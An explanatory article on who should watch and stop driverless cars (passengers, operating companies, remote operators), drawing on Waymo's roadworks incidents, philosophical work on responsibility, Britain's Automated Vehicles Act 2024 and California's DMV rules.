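# Who should supervise and stop a driverless car: passengers, mobility operators and remote operators

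## The people and companies involved in a driverless trip

A driverless car's automated system does all the driving within set limits, and nobody on board is required to take over. In the United States, such cars work mainly as robotaxis, which passengers hail through an app. Staff at the company that runs the service can help the car from a control room. People disagree over whether the passengers, the company or its remote staff should watch the road and stop the car when it drives dangerously.

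### A trip into a closed freeway lane

In May 2026 Elliot Slade and his fiancée took a robotaxi from San Mateo to their home in San Francisco. The car belonged to Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet and the leading robotaxi company in the United States. On Highway 101 it came to roadworks and tried to merge into other lanes. Then, as Slade told Johns (2026), in *Trapped in a haywire Waymo*, it drove through the cones and sped up. A highway patrol car chased it, and the couple heard shouts of "Stop Waymo". In CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo*, Slade said the car accelerated for roughly 20 seconds and put its speed at 70 miles an hour. The car eventually took an exit and pulled over in a residential neighbourhood. A Waymo representative came on the line only after it had stopped, and asked whether the couple wanted to continue the journey.

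The riders and the police both saw the danger, but neither could operate the brakes. Slade said that he could not jump into the driver's seat, that "no one was picking up", and that he and his fiancée could not even open the door. This is one frightened passenger's account, and it does not establish whether the car had a stop control that he overlooked or when Waymo's staff first saw what was happening. The representative had some view of the ride, because she said it looked stressful from what she could see.

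The automated system had full control of the car and did not treat the lane as closed. Waymo explained in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, that the software either failed to recognise freeway construction zones or prioritised avoiding other hazards. The filing lists six entries into closed roadworks in Phoenix in April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day in May. The remedy was mostly new software, but Waymo also made operational changes to "enable more Remote Assistance capability" once a car has entered such a zone. Evidently its remote staff could do less in that situation than the company wanted.

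Police can also stop a driverless car by blocking its path. On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 to clear debris when a Waymo tried to pass them. They blocked it with their patrol vehicles, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*.

### Who is who

An occupant is anyone inside the car who is not driving it, whether a paying rider, a guest or the car's owner. The mobility operator is the company that runs the ride service and oversees its trips. The developer makes the automated driving system and vouches for how it drives. A remote operator is a person who monitors, advises, stops or drives the car from a distance. A private owner keeps a driverless car for personal use and may ride in it without a mobility operator overseeing the trip.

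Waymo is both developer and mobility operator. It also owns every car in the July recall, so it had no dealers or other owners to notify. Other services divide these roles between companies. In Austin and Atlanta, passengers book Waymo's cars through the ride-hailing company Uber (Herger 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). Uber also plans a Houston service with the carmaker Lucid and the developer Nuro (Jacobs, *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones*). In such arrangements, the company whose app the passenger uses may be unable to send commands to the car.

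The French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024) sets out the European Union's requirements for cars whose safety concept includes a remote operator. The car must give occupants an audiovisual means of calling the operator, who must be able to see both the cabin and the surroundings and open a powered door remotely. French law also divides the work in the control room between one person who carries out the interventions and a supervisor who checks that staff follow the procedures.

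### The driving task, the operating limits and the safe stop

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) summarises SAE's definition of the driving task, which covers steering, braking, accelerating, detecting and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and making the car noticeable to others where needed. It excludes choosing the destination or the route.

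SAE sorts automation into levels from 0 to 5 by how much of the driving the system does. Up to Level 2, a human driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the system does all the driving, but a person must take over when prompted. At Level 4, which includes today's robotaxis, the system also handles its own failures and limits, so nobody on board has to be ready to take over. Level 5 would work the same way, but with no restriction on where or when the car can drive.

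The operating limits of a Level 4 car (the standard's term is "operational design domain") are the conditions in which its system can do the driving: certain roads, areas, speeds or weather. A regulator or the company can also narrow the conditions in which the car may run. On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after they again drove into roadworks, and Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

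When a car cannot go on, it should bring itself to a minimal risk condition, meaning a stopped and relatively safe state. The EU rules require the car to do this when it reaches its operating limits, and to warn any remote operator. The car may leave that state only after its self-checks or a human operator confirm that the cause is gone. German law, as Shi and colleagues describe it, also requires the car to stop this way after a technical failure, at the edge of the licensed area, and wherever it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule.

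All of these triggers depend on the car detecting that something is wrong. If the system mistakes a closed lane for an open one, it will neither stop nor ask for help. The argument over human supervision is mostly about dangers like this that the system fails to recognise.

### Four kinds of remote work

Engineers and lawmakers use the words for remote work inconsistently, but four terms are enough to describe what a person in a control room may be doing.

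| Kind of work | What the remote operator does | Example | Who performs the driving task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote monitoring | Observes data from the car without influencing its movement | Watching the camera feed as a car passes roadworks | The automated system |
| Remote assistance | Gives information, advice or permission | Telling the car that a supposed obstacle is only a shadow | The automated system |
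| Remote intervention | Overrides the system with a command, without steering | Ordering a safe stop | The automated system, until it stops or switches off |
| Remote driving | Steers, brakes or accelerates in real time | Steering the car around an obstruction, then handing back | The remote operator |

Shi and colleagues recognise only two basic forms of remote operation, assistance and driving, which differ in how the car uses the remote operator's input. Automated driving software senses the surroundings, plans a path and speed, and acts through the steering, throttle and brakes. The operator's work is assistance if the car uses the input only in sensing or planning, and driving if the input goes straight to the controllers or actuators.

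Remote assistance can involve the same equipment as remote driving. A remote operator might turn a steering wheel to show how to get round an object, and this would still be assistance if the software treated the movement only as evidence about the object. On this definition, a person who proposes a path is not driving, because the car can check the proposal, replan or refuse. Whether advisers still share in the driving is disputed. Waymo's remote staff may pick a lane or propose a path, and Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* calls these major decisions about where the car goes next.

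Shi and colleagues treat monitoring as part of the other two categories in their framework because, they argue, nobody can watch effectively without knowing what to look for and react to. They cite a 2025 paper by Maria-Magdalena Wolf and others in which "remote intervention" covers releasing a car to start, initiating a safe stop, switching the system off, and using the horn or lights. French law uses the term more broadly, to include approving a manoeuvre or changing the route. Shi and colleagues would class much of this as assistance or leave it out as route planning.

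News accounts seldom give enough detail to show whether remote staff suggested a path or drove the car themselves. On 20 November 2026, an empty Waymo became stuck at a police scene in Phoenix. An officer called the company's support line, and staff "remotely guided the car out", according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix*. Waymo says the car backed up and rerouted after the call. Neither description shows which kind of help the staff gave.

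None of this work is necessarily supervision, which means watching a car continuously to notice danger and intervene without being asked. Shi and colleagues consider continuous watching essential to remote driving. They also require it when a remote operator's advice sends the car beyond its operating limits, because the car may then ignore an object it had detected. Within those limits, they consider it optional. German law requires Level 4 cars to have a remote operator called a "technical supervisor". Despite the title, this person has no general duty to watch continuously and acts when the car asks for support. On an ordinary trip, then, there may well be no person watching the road.

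### Four meanings of "responsible"

Asking who is responsible for a driverless car can mean asking who has the task of watching or stopping it, who is morally to blame if it does harm, whom the law can punish, or who has to pay. These may be different people or companies. A remote operator may have to answer the car's requests but need not watch for problems. If a car injured a road worker, the operating company or its insurer might owe compensation even though no individual was morally to blame.

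A driverless car can also commit an offence for which the law can punish nobody. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, watched a Waymo make an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket, because state law as then interpreted allowed tickets only for an actual driver. The Los Angeles Times' *Can driverless cars get tickets?* (2025) contrasts this with Arizona and Texas, where officers may cite the registered owner even when no human is present. California has since changed its rules so that police can cite the company that owns the car, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Companies also have legal duties that go well beyond traffic tickets.

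People are usually morally to blame for failing to prevent a harm only if they knew of the danger, could affect the outcome, and had a role or duty that called for them to act. Ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who should have known, as is lack of power for someone who gave that power away or designed the car so that nobody would have it. A duty may come from a job, a promise, or being the only person in a position to prevent serious harm with little effort or risk.

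On Slade's trip, these conditions were divided among different people. He and his fiancée knew of the danger but, by his account, could do nothing about it. The remote staff had a role, but their power depended on what they could do from the control room, and their knowledge depended on whether anything had alerted them in time. Waymo had power over the whole fleet and knew of the general problem. Its safety committee had begun reviewing the Phoenix incidents on 20 April and had restricted freeway driving until it had countermeasures in place. But knowing of a pattern is different from knowing that a particular car is accelerating past cones.

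### Where driverless services run

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Waymo recalled its entire driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles in late November 2026. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gives the company's figure of 13 operating areas, while *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) counts 15 metropolitan areas. Freeway rides had been available in only five areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Bloomberg's estimates, which Herger reproduces, show that San Francisco had the most cars, with more than 1,200.

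Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Tesla and Amazon's Zoox run competing services, and Tesla has launched its Cybercab in Austin (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*). Waymo reportedly wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, and an expansion of that size takes remote operators as well as vehicles (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

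## The view that the occupant should watch the road and intervene

An occupied car already has a person on board, whereas an operating company has to hire and train remote staff. The occupant can see the road without a video link and may notice something that the sensors miss or the software misreads, as Slade did when his car drove through the cones. Occupants also chose the trip and benefit from it, unlike the road workers, cyclists and pedestrians nearby. They have good reason to pay attention, because they could die in a crash.

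The philosopher Antti Kauppinen develops the point about choice with an example in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* Jerry's well-maintained self-driving car goes out of control through freak circumstances and can either hit Janey, who is sunbathing in a park, or plunge into a ravine with Jerry inside. Kauppinen argues that the car should, by default, direct more of the risk towards Jerry, because he travelled voluntarily, could have known that using a car might endanger someone, and had reasonable alternatives. Jerry is not to blame, but it would be unfair to make Janey bear the consequences of his choice. Kauppinen also borrows the philosopher Sven Nyholm's comparison of users of self-driving cars to managers who share responsibility for work that others do.

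Many people seem to share the intuition that the occupant is responsible. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, ran seven experiments in which 2,668 participants judged accidents that injured a pedestrian. The occupant was the owner of a driverless car, a robotaxi passenger or a passenger in an ordinary taxi, and none could control the vehicle. Participants held the occupants of driverless cars more responsible than the ordinary taxi passenger. They expected these occupants to foresee the possible consequences of using such a car, but did not see them as having more control. In a small preliminary survey, *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), some fire service staff likewise placed primary responsibility on an autonomous ambulance's crew, though the questionnaire did not specify whether the crew had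 any chance to intervene.

This makes a better case for holding occupants answerable for choosing to ride than for making them watch. Jerry would be just as liable if he had watched the road throughout. The pattern that Zhai and colleagues found also held when the occupant was not in the car and so could not be expected to watch the road. A duty to watch also depends on the premise that watching would prevent harm.

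### The test of fewer accidents

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, make the duty depend on that premise. They assume that driverless cars will have fewer and less severe accidents than average drivers do, since otherwise the cars should not be on the road. If these cars would have noticeably fewer accidents with a person ready to intervene than without one, there is a good case for requiring it. In their example, driverless cars cut accidents by 15 per cent and watchful occupants cut deaths by another 15 per cent. With the 32,000 annual road deaths that they quote for the United States, the occupants would save more than 4,000 lives a year.

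The duty covers only dangers that a person could reasonably have anticipated and reacted to in time. An occupant would have no duty to prevent a collision with a child who ran out from behind a parked van, but might have one if the car were heading steadily for a line of cones. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin also see the duty as a way of letting the technology develop gradually.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin doubt that it would pass the test for long. A car that drives well until it fails gives no warning, whereas a tired, angry or distracted driver may give some. Occupants may also take over when nothing is wrong, and as the cars improve, such mistakes could come to cause more accidents than the occupants prevent. Dangerous situations would also be very rare. German cars had about one injury accident for every 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009, and Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin imagine a driverless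 car having one in roughly 2 million. Someone who travelled 15,000 kilometres a year would have to watch the road for more than 130 years, on average, before such an accident. They expect few people to stay that attentive and cite experiments that support this, but they leave the final answer to future data.

*Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes drivers of partly automated cars as legally and morally required to constantly monitor an opaque system, with little training. Occupants of a driverless car would find the same duty even harder, because the car would need help less often.

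### The objection from false blame

Even if the data show that people usually cannot intervene in time, a state might keep the duty to do so and prosecute occupants after fatal crashes. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin consider this indefensible. They draw on the legal theorists Simester and von Hirsch, who hold that the state tells the public that someone did wrong when it convicts them, and that people have a moral right not to have the state say this of them falsely. An occupant who never had a real chance to foresee or prevent a death did not cause it by inattention, so a conviction would be a false public accusation. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin call this a form of "defamation", made worse by the state's authority. The wrong is most obvious with a charge such as murder, but they argue that it extends to negligence.

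The argument depends on whether the person had a real chance to act, so it rules out a duty of constant watching if people typically cannot perform it, but it does not rule out every duty. An ordinary person can take over after a clear warning, or refuse to set off in a car with an obvious fault, and Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin themselves see no difficulty where the car gives timely warning. An occupant who happens to see a danger and has a working stop control may also have a real chance to act, which would support a much narrower duty. Slade, by his own account, could not stop the car, so it would be mistaken to blame him however closely he was watching. The argument also does not count against asking riders to look up now and then, because asking them does not involve blaming anyone.

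The case is harder if watching works only occasionally. Suppose alert occupants could prevent one crash in ten. A duty to watch would then save lives, and the accident test would favour it. Yet in the other nine crashes, the occupant could not have prevented the crash even by watching. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's limit on the duty excuses those nine occupants in principle, but a court would have to work out afterwards which crashes were preventable. If it presumed that every inattentive occupant was at fault, it would usually be wrong. Such a duty seems defensible only if the prosecution has to prove that the occupant could have prevented the crash.

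### Paying without watching

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin also consider a system in which users would have no duty to watch the road or intervene, and might have no way of intervening. Users would still pay for accidents, because they chose to use a machine that they knew might hurt someone.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept a version in which all owners and users of driverless cars share the cost of any accident caused by a well-maintained, up-to-date car that nobody has tampered with. The money could come from a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps partly based on the miles each person travels. Users owe similar shares because they take similar risks, and paying implies no wrongdoing.

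They reject the version that charges the individual who was using the car at the time, because that person did nothing different from any other user and was simply unlucky. A defender of individual charging could answer that people already judge human drivers partly by luck. The philosopher Thomas Nagel gives the example of a driver who kills a child who has run into the road. A driver who took every care has nothing to reproach himself for, but one who was going a little too fast deserves serious blame, even though the same speed would have been a minor fault had no child appeared. By this reasoning, someone slightly at fault for choosing to travel by car could deserve serious blame if the car happens to kill someone.

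Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that Nagel needs a sharp line between the faultless driver and the faulty one, and that no such line exists. Even careful driving puts other people at some risk, so no driver is entirely without fault. If luck made no difference to the blame a faultless driver deserves but a great difference for a driver even slightly at fault, every careful driver in a fatal accident would deserve heavy blame, which even Nagel does not believe.

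Kauppinen objects that bad luck may clear users of blame but not of liability, which in his sense requires only that they voluntarily took a foreseeable risk. The objection is strong when the harm is bodily, because policyholders cannot share an injury. It is weaker when the harm is financial, because a shared fund spreads the cost among the people who chose the risk, and the injured stranger pays nothing. Neither Kauppinen's argument nor the shared fund gives anyone a reason to watch the road.

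### Britain's user-in-charge

British law keeps a duty similar to the one that the false-blame objection does not rule out. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car travels autonomously only if no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately, so a car that is safe only with someone watching cannot qualify as self-driving. Some qualifying cars may still need a user-in-charge, meaning a person inside who is in a position to control the car but is not controlling it, and these cars are not strictly driverless.

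The user-in-charge must be awake, in the driving seat, licensed and within the limits for alcohol and drugs, according to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025). They do not have to watch the road and may use the car's built-in screen, which switches off when the car needs a driver. Using a hand-held phone remains illegal.

The joint report by the law commissions for England and Wales and for Scotland distinguishes monitoring from receptivity. A person can respond to a fire alarm without having watched it, and a user-in-charge can respond to a transition demand, the car's timed request to take over, without having watched the road. The commissions rejected any duty to respond to outside events without such a demand. By contrast, German law requires users to take over when "obvious circumstances" show that the car is no longer in conditions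 suited to driving itself, and French law requires them to make way for emergency vehicles. Australia's National Transport Commission recommended that users also stay alert for mechanical failures.

The commissions thought these rules expected too much of people who had been allowed to stop paying attention. A user reading email might miss a road sign, and a user who is deaf or playing loud music might not hear a siren. Even fully engaged drivers often cope badly with a burst tyre, and incidents involving blow-outs killed 612 people in the United States in 2019. The commissions also feared that legislators would base such lists on what the cars could not do, and that users would then be blamed for the system's failures. This is close to Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's worry about false accusation. The commissions did accept that anyone on board should respond to a small fire inside the car, since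 dealing with it is not part of the driving task.

While the self-driving feature is engaged, the user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. The Act makes four exceptions:

- The car has issued a valid transition demand and the time for taking over has run out. The immunity continues if the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with the missed handover, as its authorisation requires.
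- The offence concerns where the car has parked or stopped, and the user-in-charge has voluntarily left it there.
- The car has used a road or entered an area without payment of a toll or charge, such as London's congestion charge.
- The feature is running outside its authorised places or conditions because the user-in-charge deliberately interfered with the equipment, or knew that someone else had done so.

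None of these exceptions punishes a user-in-charge for failing to notice a danger on the road. It is a separate offence to engage the feature when a competent and careful user would have found it obvious that the car was in a dangerous state. That duty applies at the moment the person switches the feature on, when they can reasonably check the car.

This arrangement depends mostly on the transition demand. The Act requires ministers to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that users, including those with disabilities, can perceive the demand and have enough time to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving safely and legally in the meantime, signal when the time is up, and cope safely if nobody responds. According to the Department for Transport, UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, sets a minimum of 10 seconds, after which the car must bring itself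 to a safe stop. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels more than 300 metres in 10 seconds. The Act fixes no period. In a call for evidence that closed in March 2026, the department asked whether Britain should set one.

Ten seconds may be too little time to take over the driving. The commissions found no single accepted takeover time, because it depends on the traffic, the person and what they were doing. Some people they consulted doubted that anyone could safely take over a moving car without much longer notice. When the period ends, the user-in-charge becomes legally responsible for the driving, even without having touched the wheel. If an alert person needs 15 seconds and the law allows 10, they would again be responsible for five seconds in which they had no real chance to act.

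The summary of the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's review, *Automated Vehicles* (2022), covers several ways a handover can go wrong. Missing the car's demand to take over would not be an offence in itself. If the car then parked safely and legally at the roadside, nobody would have committed an offence, but if it stopped in a live motorway lane, the user-in-charge could have committed one. A car might also turn the wrong way into a one-way street just before the person takes over. The commissions recommended a defence for someone who has just taken over and could not reasonably have prevented the offence, and the Act protects a driver whose own conduct after taking over meets the standard of a careful and competent driver. A user-in-charge who has a stroke cannot respond to the demand. The commissions proposed a specific defence for Scotland and described the existing law on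 medical emergencies at the wheel as unsatisfactory.

In court, whoever relies on the immunity must generally prove that the person was the user-in-charge at the time and that no transition period had expired. This would be hard to prove from memory, but UN Regulation 157 makes it easier by requiring the car to record when the system switches on or off and when it issues a demand.

### People who could not travel alone

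A duty to watch the road would exclude many of the people who stand to gain most from a driverless car. Parents could not send a child to school alone, a blind person could not use the car unaccompanied, and a drunk person could not take it home. Nobody could sleep during the trip. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin at first treat much of this as a loss of usefulness without immediate ethical relevance, but they later count the exclusion of blind, disabled and elderly people as a reason against the duty.

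The loss to disabled people would be considerable. The Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales cite a 2018 London strategy, which reported that disabled residents made a third fewer trips than other Londoners. In England in 2019, adults with mobility difficulties averaged 21 trips a year by taxi or private hire car, compared with 11 for the general population. Cheaper driverless services could help them, though some rely on a human driver to help them from the door to the car.

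Excluding people who cannot watch the road can also reduce safety. A drunk person who is not allowed to ride home in a driverless car might drive an ordinary one instead. If a duty to watch led even a few people to do this, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's test would have to count their crashes against the lives that watchful occupants saved.

The duty to watch could apply only to occupants who are able to do it. This is consistent if the car is already safe enough without a watcher and watching is an extra precaution, just as a swimmer at a guarded beach may have a duty to help that a non-swimmer lacks. But if the car needs a watcher to be safe, the exemption makes no sense, because a car carrying only a sleeping child would endanger the child and everyone nearby. Limiting the duty also does not solve the problem that able adults cannot keep watching for a danger that almost never comes.

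Britain instead distinguishes cars that need a user-in-charge from those that do not. If a car needs one, a group of drunk friends cannot legally all sit in the passenger seats and let it drive them home. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, it is an offence to use a car on the road with nobody in a position to control it, unless the car is running a feature that the government has authorised for use without a user-in-charge and a licensed operator oversees the journey. Everyone on board is then a passenger, and the operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on the trip.

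## The view that the operating company should be responsible

Britain's rule that a licensed operator must oversee every trip without a user-in-charge reflects a wider view that the company running the cars should be responsible for their safety. A rider chooses the destination, but the company controls the streets, hours, weather and speeds in which its cars run, how many cars it sends out, and how many people it employs in the control room. The company also profits from the rides, so if oversight is expensive, it can pay for it and pass some of the cost on to its customers.

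The company also learns from all of its trips. Some dangers, like those in the Phoenix roadworks incidents, become clear only as a pattern across many trips, and the company can respond by changing the whole fleet. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* gives two other examples. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 after several of them passed school buses with flashing red lights, and in May 2026 it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. Pausing service protects people without relying on a passenger or remote operator to notice the water in time.

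The argument is weaker once a particular car reaches the cones, because the company can then act only through its software or someone in the control room.

Control over a fleet also does not guarantee that a company will solve a problem it knows about. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the freeway incidents of November 2026 happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar incidents in May. Waymo had the data, the authority and a strong commercial reason to succeed, but three of its cars still entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Making the company responsible therefore works best with a regulator that can check its remedy and restrict the service if the remedy fails.

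### The risk of delaying safer cars

The main argument against placing a heavy burden on companies is that it could slow a technology that saves lives. Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* reports Waymo's analysis of 220 million driverless miles up to March 2026, in which its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than an average human driver. At that rate, a rule that keeps people in ordinary cars for an extra year also causes injuries, though nobody will trace them to the rule. techUK, the British technology trade association, also argues that driverless cars would remove the human error that contributes to 88 per cent of road accidents. That figure overstates the likely gain, because driverless cars make errors of their own, such as mistaking a closed lane for an open one.

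Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin consider whether the law should limit manufacturers' liability to promote the technology. They discuss the philosopher Patrick Lin's worry that even if driverless cars halved road deaths, some of the people killed would have survived if humans had still been driving, so the law would seem to trade some lives for others. They reply that nobody knows beforehand who the victims will be and that the cars lower the risk for each person, so everyone has a reason to accept them.

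The reply holds only if driverless cars lower the risk for everybody. A fleet could injure far fewer people on average than human drivers do and still put freeway road crews in more danger. Those workers could reasonably object if the law excused the company from dealing with roadworks because its cars were safer elsewhere.

The worry about delay also applies to some burdens much more than to others. The prospect of unlimited damages might keep a company out of a market, whereas a duty to answer calls from the police mostly requires some staff. Regulators can also restrict a service without ending it. After the freeway ban, Waymo kept running its cars as normal on California's surface streets, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. And if a law relieved the company of the cost of crashes, injured people, insurers or taxpayers would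 bear it instead, and the company would have less reason to prevent crashes.

### Britain's two responsible bodies

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* divides the company's role in two. Each authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, which is responsible for how the car drives. A developer or carmaker would most naturally fill this role. The government will publish the entity's name in a register, and the entity must appoint a manager responsible for giving regulators the information they need. If the car commits a traffic infraction, the regulator may sanction the entity.

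According to the Department for Transport's call for evidence, the entity must ensure that its cars drive safely and legally throughout their lives. It must also be of good repute, competent and financially sound, with enough money to keep the software up to date, meet the regulator's demands and pay any penalties or redress. The department suggests that a company might show that it meets the financial test with insurance or an overdraft as well as cash, so that smaller firms are not shut out.

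The Act's explanatory notes compare the second body, the no-user-in-charge operator, to a bus operator. It must know where its vehicles are, have them maintained and insured, and take general responsibility for their safe operation. The department says the operator must also detect and respond to problems such as breakdowns, passengers in difficulty, badly loaded goods, emergencies that involve the public or the authorities, and the limitations of the automated driving system. It might send out a support vehicle, talk to passengers, advise the automated system or, to a limited extent, have someone drive the car remotely.

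This duty to detect problems is probably a duty to monitor the state of the vehicle and the progress of the journey, not to watch the road. A car that is safe only with someone watching cannot qualify as self-driving. The Act does not say that the watcher must be on board, so a car that relied on someone in a control room to brake would not qualify either.

One company may hold both roles, and the government says it will design an integrated scheme for such firms. The regulator can issue compliance notices, order redress, impose fines, and vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation or licence. The Law Commissions found that existing offences such as fraud and corporate manslaughter left gaps, so the Act also makes it a crime for either body to mislead the regulator about safety or withhold safety information from it. This addresses a weakness in the case for company responsibility, because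 the company holds most of the evidence about its own cars and the regulator needs some way to punish it for hiding that evidence.

### A failure in roadworks

If a British driverless taxi carrying one passenger mistook a closed lane for an open one, drove past the cones and stopped beside a road crew, the two bodies would have different tasks.

| Stage | Authorised self-driving entity | No-user-in-charge operator |
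|---|---|---|
| Before the trip | Ensures that the car can drive safely and legally wherever its authorisation allows | Maintains the car and prepares staff and procedures for a trip that goes wrong |
| The car passes the cones | Answers for the driving | Must detect that something is wrong |
| The car is stationary among the workers | Answers for the car's choice of stopping place | Speaks to the passenger, deals with the crew or the police, and arranges for the car to leave |
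| Afterwards | Corrects the software and satisfies the regulator that the car still passes the self-driving test | Corrects any fault in its monitoring or response |

If a driverless car enters a closed lane and the control room takes ten minutes to notice, the self-driving entity is responsible for the car entering the lane and the operator is responsible for the delay. The regulator could act against both. If one company holds both roles, it could lose its authorisation over the first failure and its licence over the second.

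The second row of the table is the hardest case. The car does not detect its own mistake, so the operator may see only a vehicle making normal progress along its route. Whether the operator notices the mistake depends largely on the alerts and data the developer built into the car. If the developer never provided a suitable alert, it seems unfair to blame the operator for missing the danger, but excusing the operator would leave nobody with an effective duty to notice it.

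One remedy is to give the operator information that does not come from the car. The Act allows ministers to require traffic authorities to supply their legal orders on road closures, speed limits and other restrictions in a standard digital form. An operator's software could compare these orders with each car's position and raise an alarm if a car entered a closed lane. This would work only if the authorities had recorded the closure promptly, and an emergency closure might not appear in time. The department has asked what capabilities operators need to detect problems but has not yet set a standard.

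### Passenger permits before operator licences

Most of this British system is not yet in use. The government cannot authorise any self-driving car until its Statement of Safety Principles takes effect. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* reports that a consultation on ten draft principles closed on 9 September 2026, and that the government expects to implement the Act in full in the second half of 2027. The draft sets the standard at that of a careful and competent human driver. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* points out that this is materially higher than the standard of the average driver, so a car that drives better than average could still fail to meet it.

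The UK government introduced permits for automated passenger services ahead of authorisation and operator licensing. The part of the Act that creates them took effect on 15 May 2026, and the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency runs the scheme. Permits are available for trials with or without a safety driver. A permit holder is exempt from taxi, private hire and bus legislation as long as it keeps to the area and vehicles the permit covers. A permit can carry conditions, which the government can enforce with compliance notices and financial penalties. Until operator licensing begins, these conditions are the most obvious way to impose safety duties on a driverless passenger service.

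According to the Department for Transport's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026), ministers made one change to the regulations after consulting on the scheme. They allowed more information to be shared with emergency responders, so that responders know how to deal with an incident involving a driverless car.

Uber and the British developer Wayve began London's first paid rides on 3 September 2026, using cars licensed as private hire vehicles rather than the new scheme. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that this older route requires a licensed driver to sit at the wheel, stay ready to intervene and remain legally responsible throughout the journey, even while the software drives. The day after the launch, no operator in London had completed the first stage of the permit process. In mid-November, Auto Express reported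 that driverless services there still lacked permit approval and that Waymo's British launch was not expected until 2027.

The government has also fallen behind on the detailed rules for operators. It promised a further consultation in the second half of 2026, once it had drafted the new framework, according to TransportXtra's *Self-driving technology framework consultation launched*. On 24 September, Mondaq's *The UK's automated vehicles (AV) regime is moving into its next phase* (2026) still expected publication "imminently". By October, techUK expected it around the turn of the year. In December, techUK's *Accelerating Physical AI Innovation and Adoption across the UK* asked the government to confirm the timetable for the full regime as soon as possible. The consultation does not appear to have been published by early December, so the duties of a British operator are still known only in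 outline.

### California's rules for companies

California, where driverless services already operate, places most of the duties on the manufacturer that holds the permit. The DMV adopted new rules in April 2026, and since 1 July a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to send the company a notice of noncompliance. The notice is not a ticket and carries no fine, according to Wheelfront. The company must give the DMV details within 72 hours, or within 24 if the case is marked for priority review, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*.

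The threat to the permit matters more than the notice. Jacobs, in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*, quotes the DMV as saying that it may restrict, suspend or revoke a permit if the manufacturer cannot fix the problem. A fine of a few hundred dollars would matter little to Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, but losing access to the freeways would affect its whole business in the state. The weakness is that a single violation may have no visible consequence, and the effect of the notices depends on how readily the DMV acts on them.

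California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the restrictions the department can impose, including limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather. Potter reports that the department used this kind of power in November, when it modified Waymo's deployment permit to exclude freeways. The ban will stay until Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the fault, so the burden of proving that its cars can cope with roadworks falls on the company rather than the state.

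During an emergency such as a fire or a shooting, the rules also let local officials send companies an electronic message that marks out the area around it. No more driverless cars may enter, and those already inside must leave. The company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave and avoid the area. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* likewise defines the duty as issuing a direction, after commenters objected that the draft went beyond the underlying statute. News reports, including Jacobs's, overstate the requirement as a duty to clear the area within two minutes.

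The difference matters if a car is boxed in by fire engines or has stopped because it cannot interpret the scene. Even if its company sends the instruction in time, the car could still be in the way. Other rules help in these cases by requiring companies to respond to emergency crews within 30 seconds on a two-way link and to give crews access to a manual override. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) adds that each company's plan must explain how to remove the vehicle from the road. The link is useful mainly once a car has stopped, because a car at 65 miles an hour covers more than half a mile in 30 seconds.

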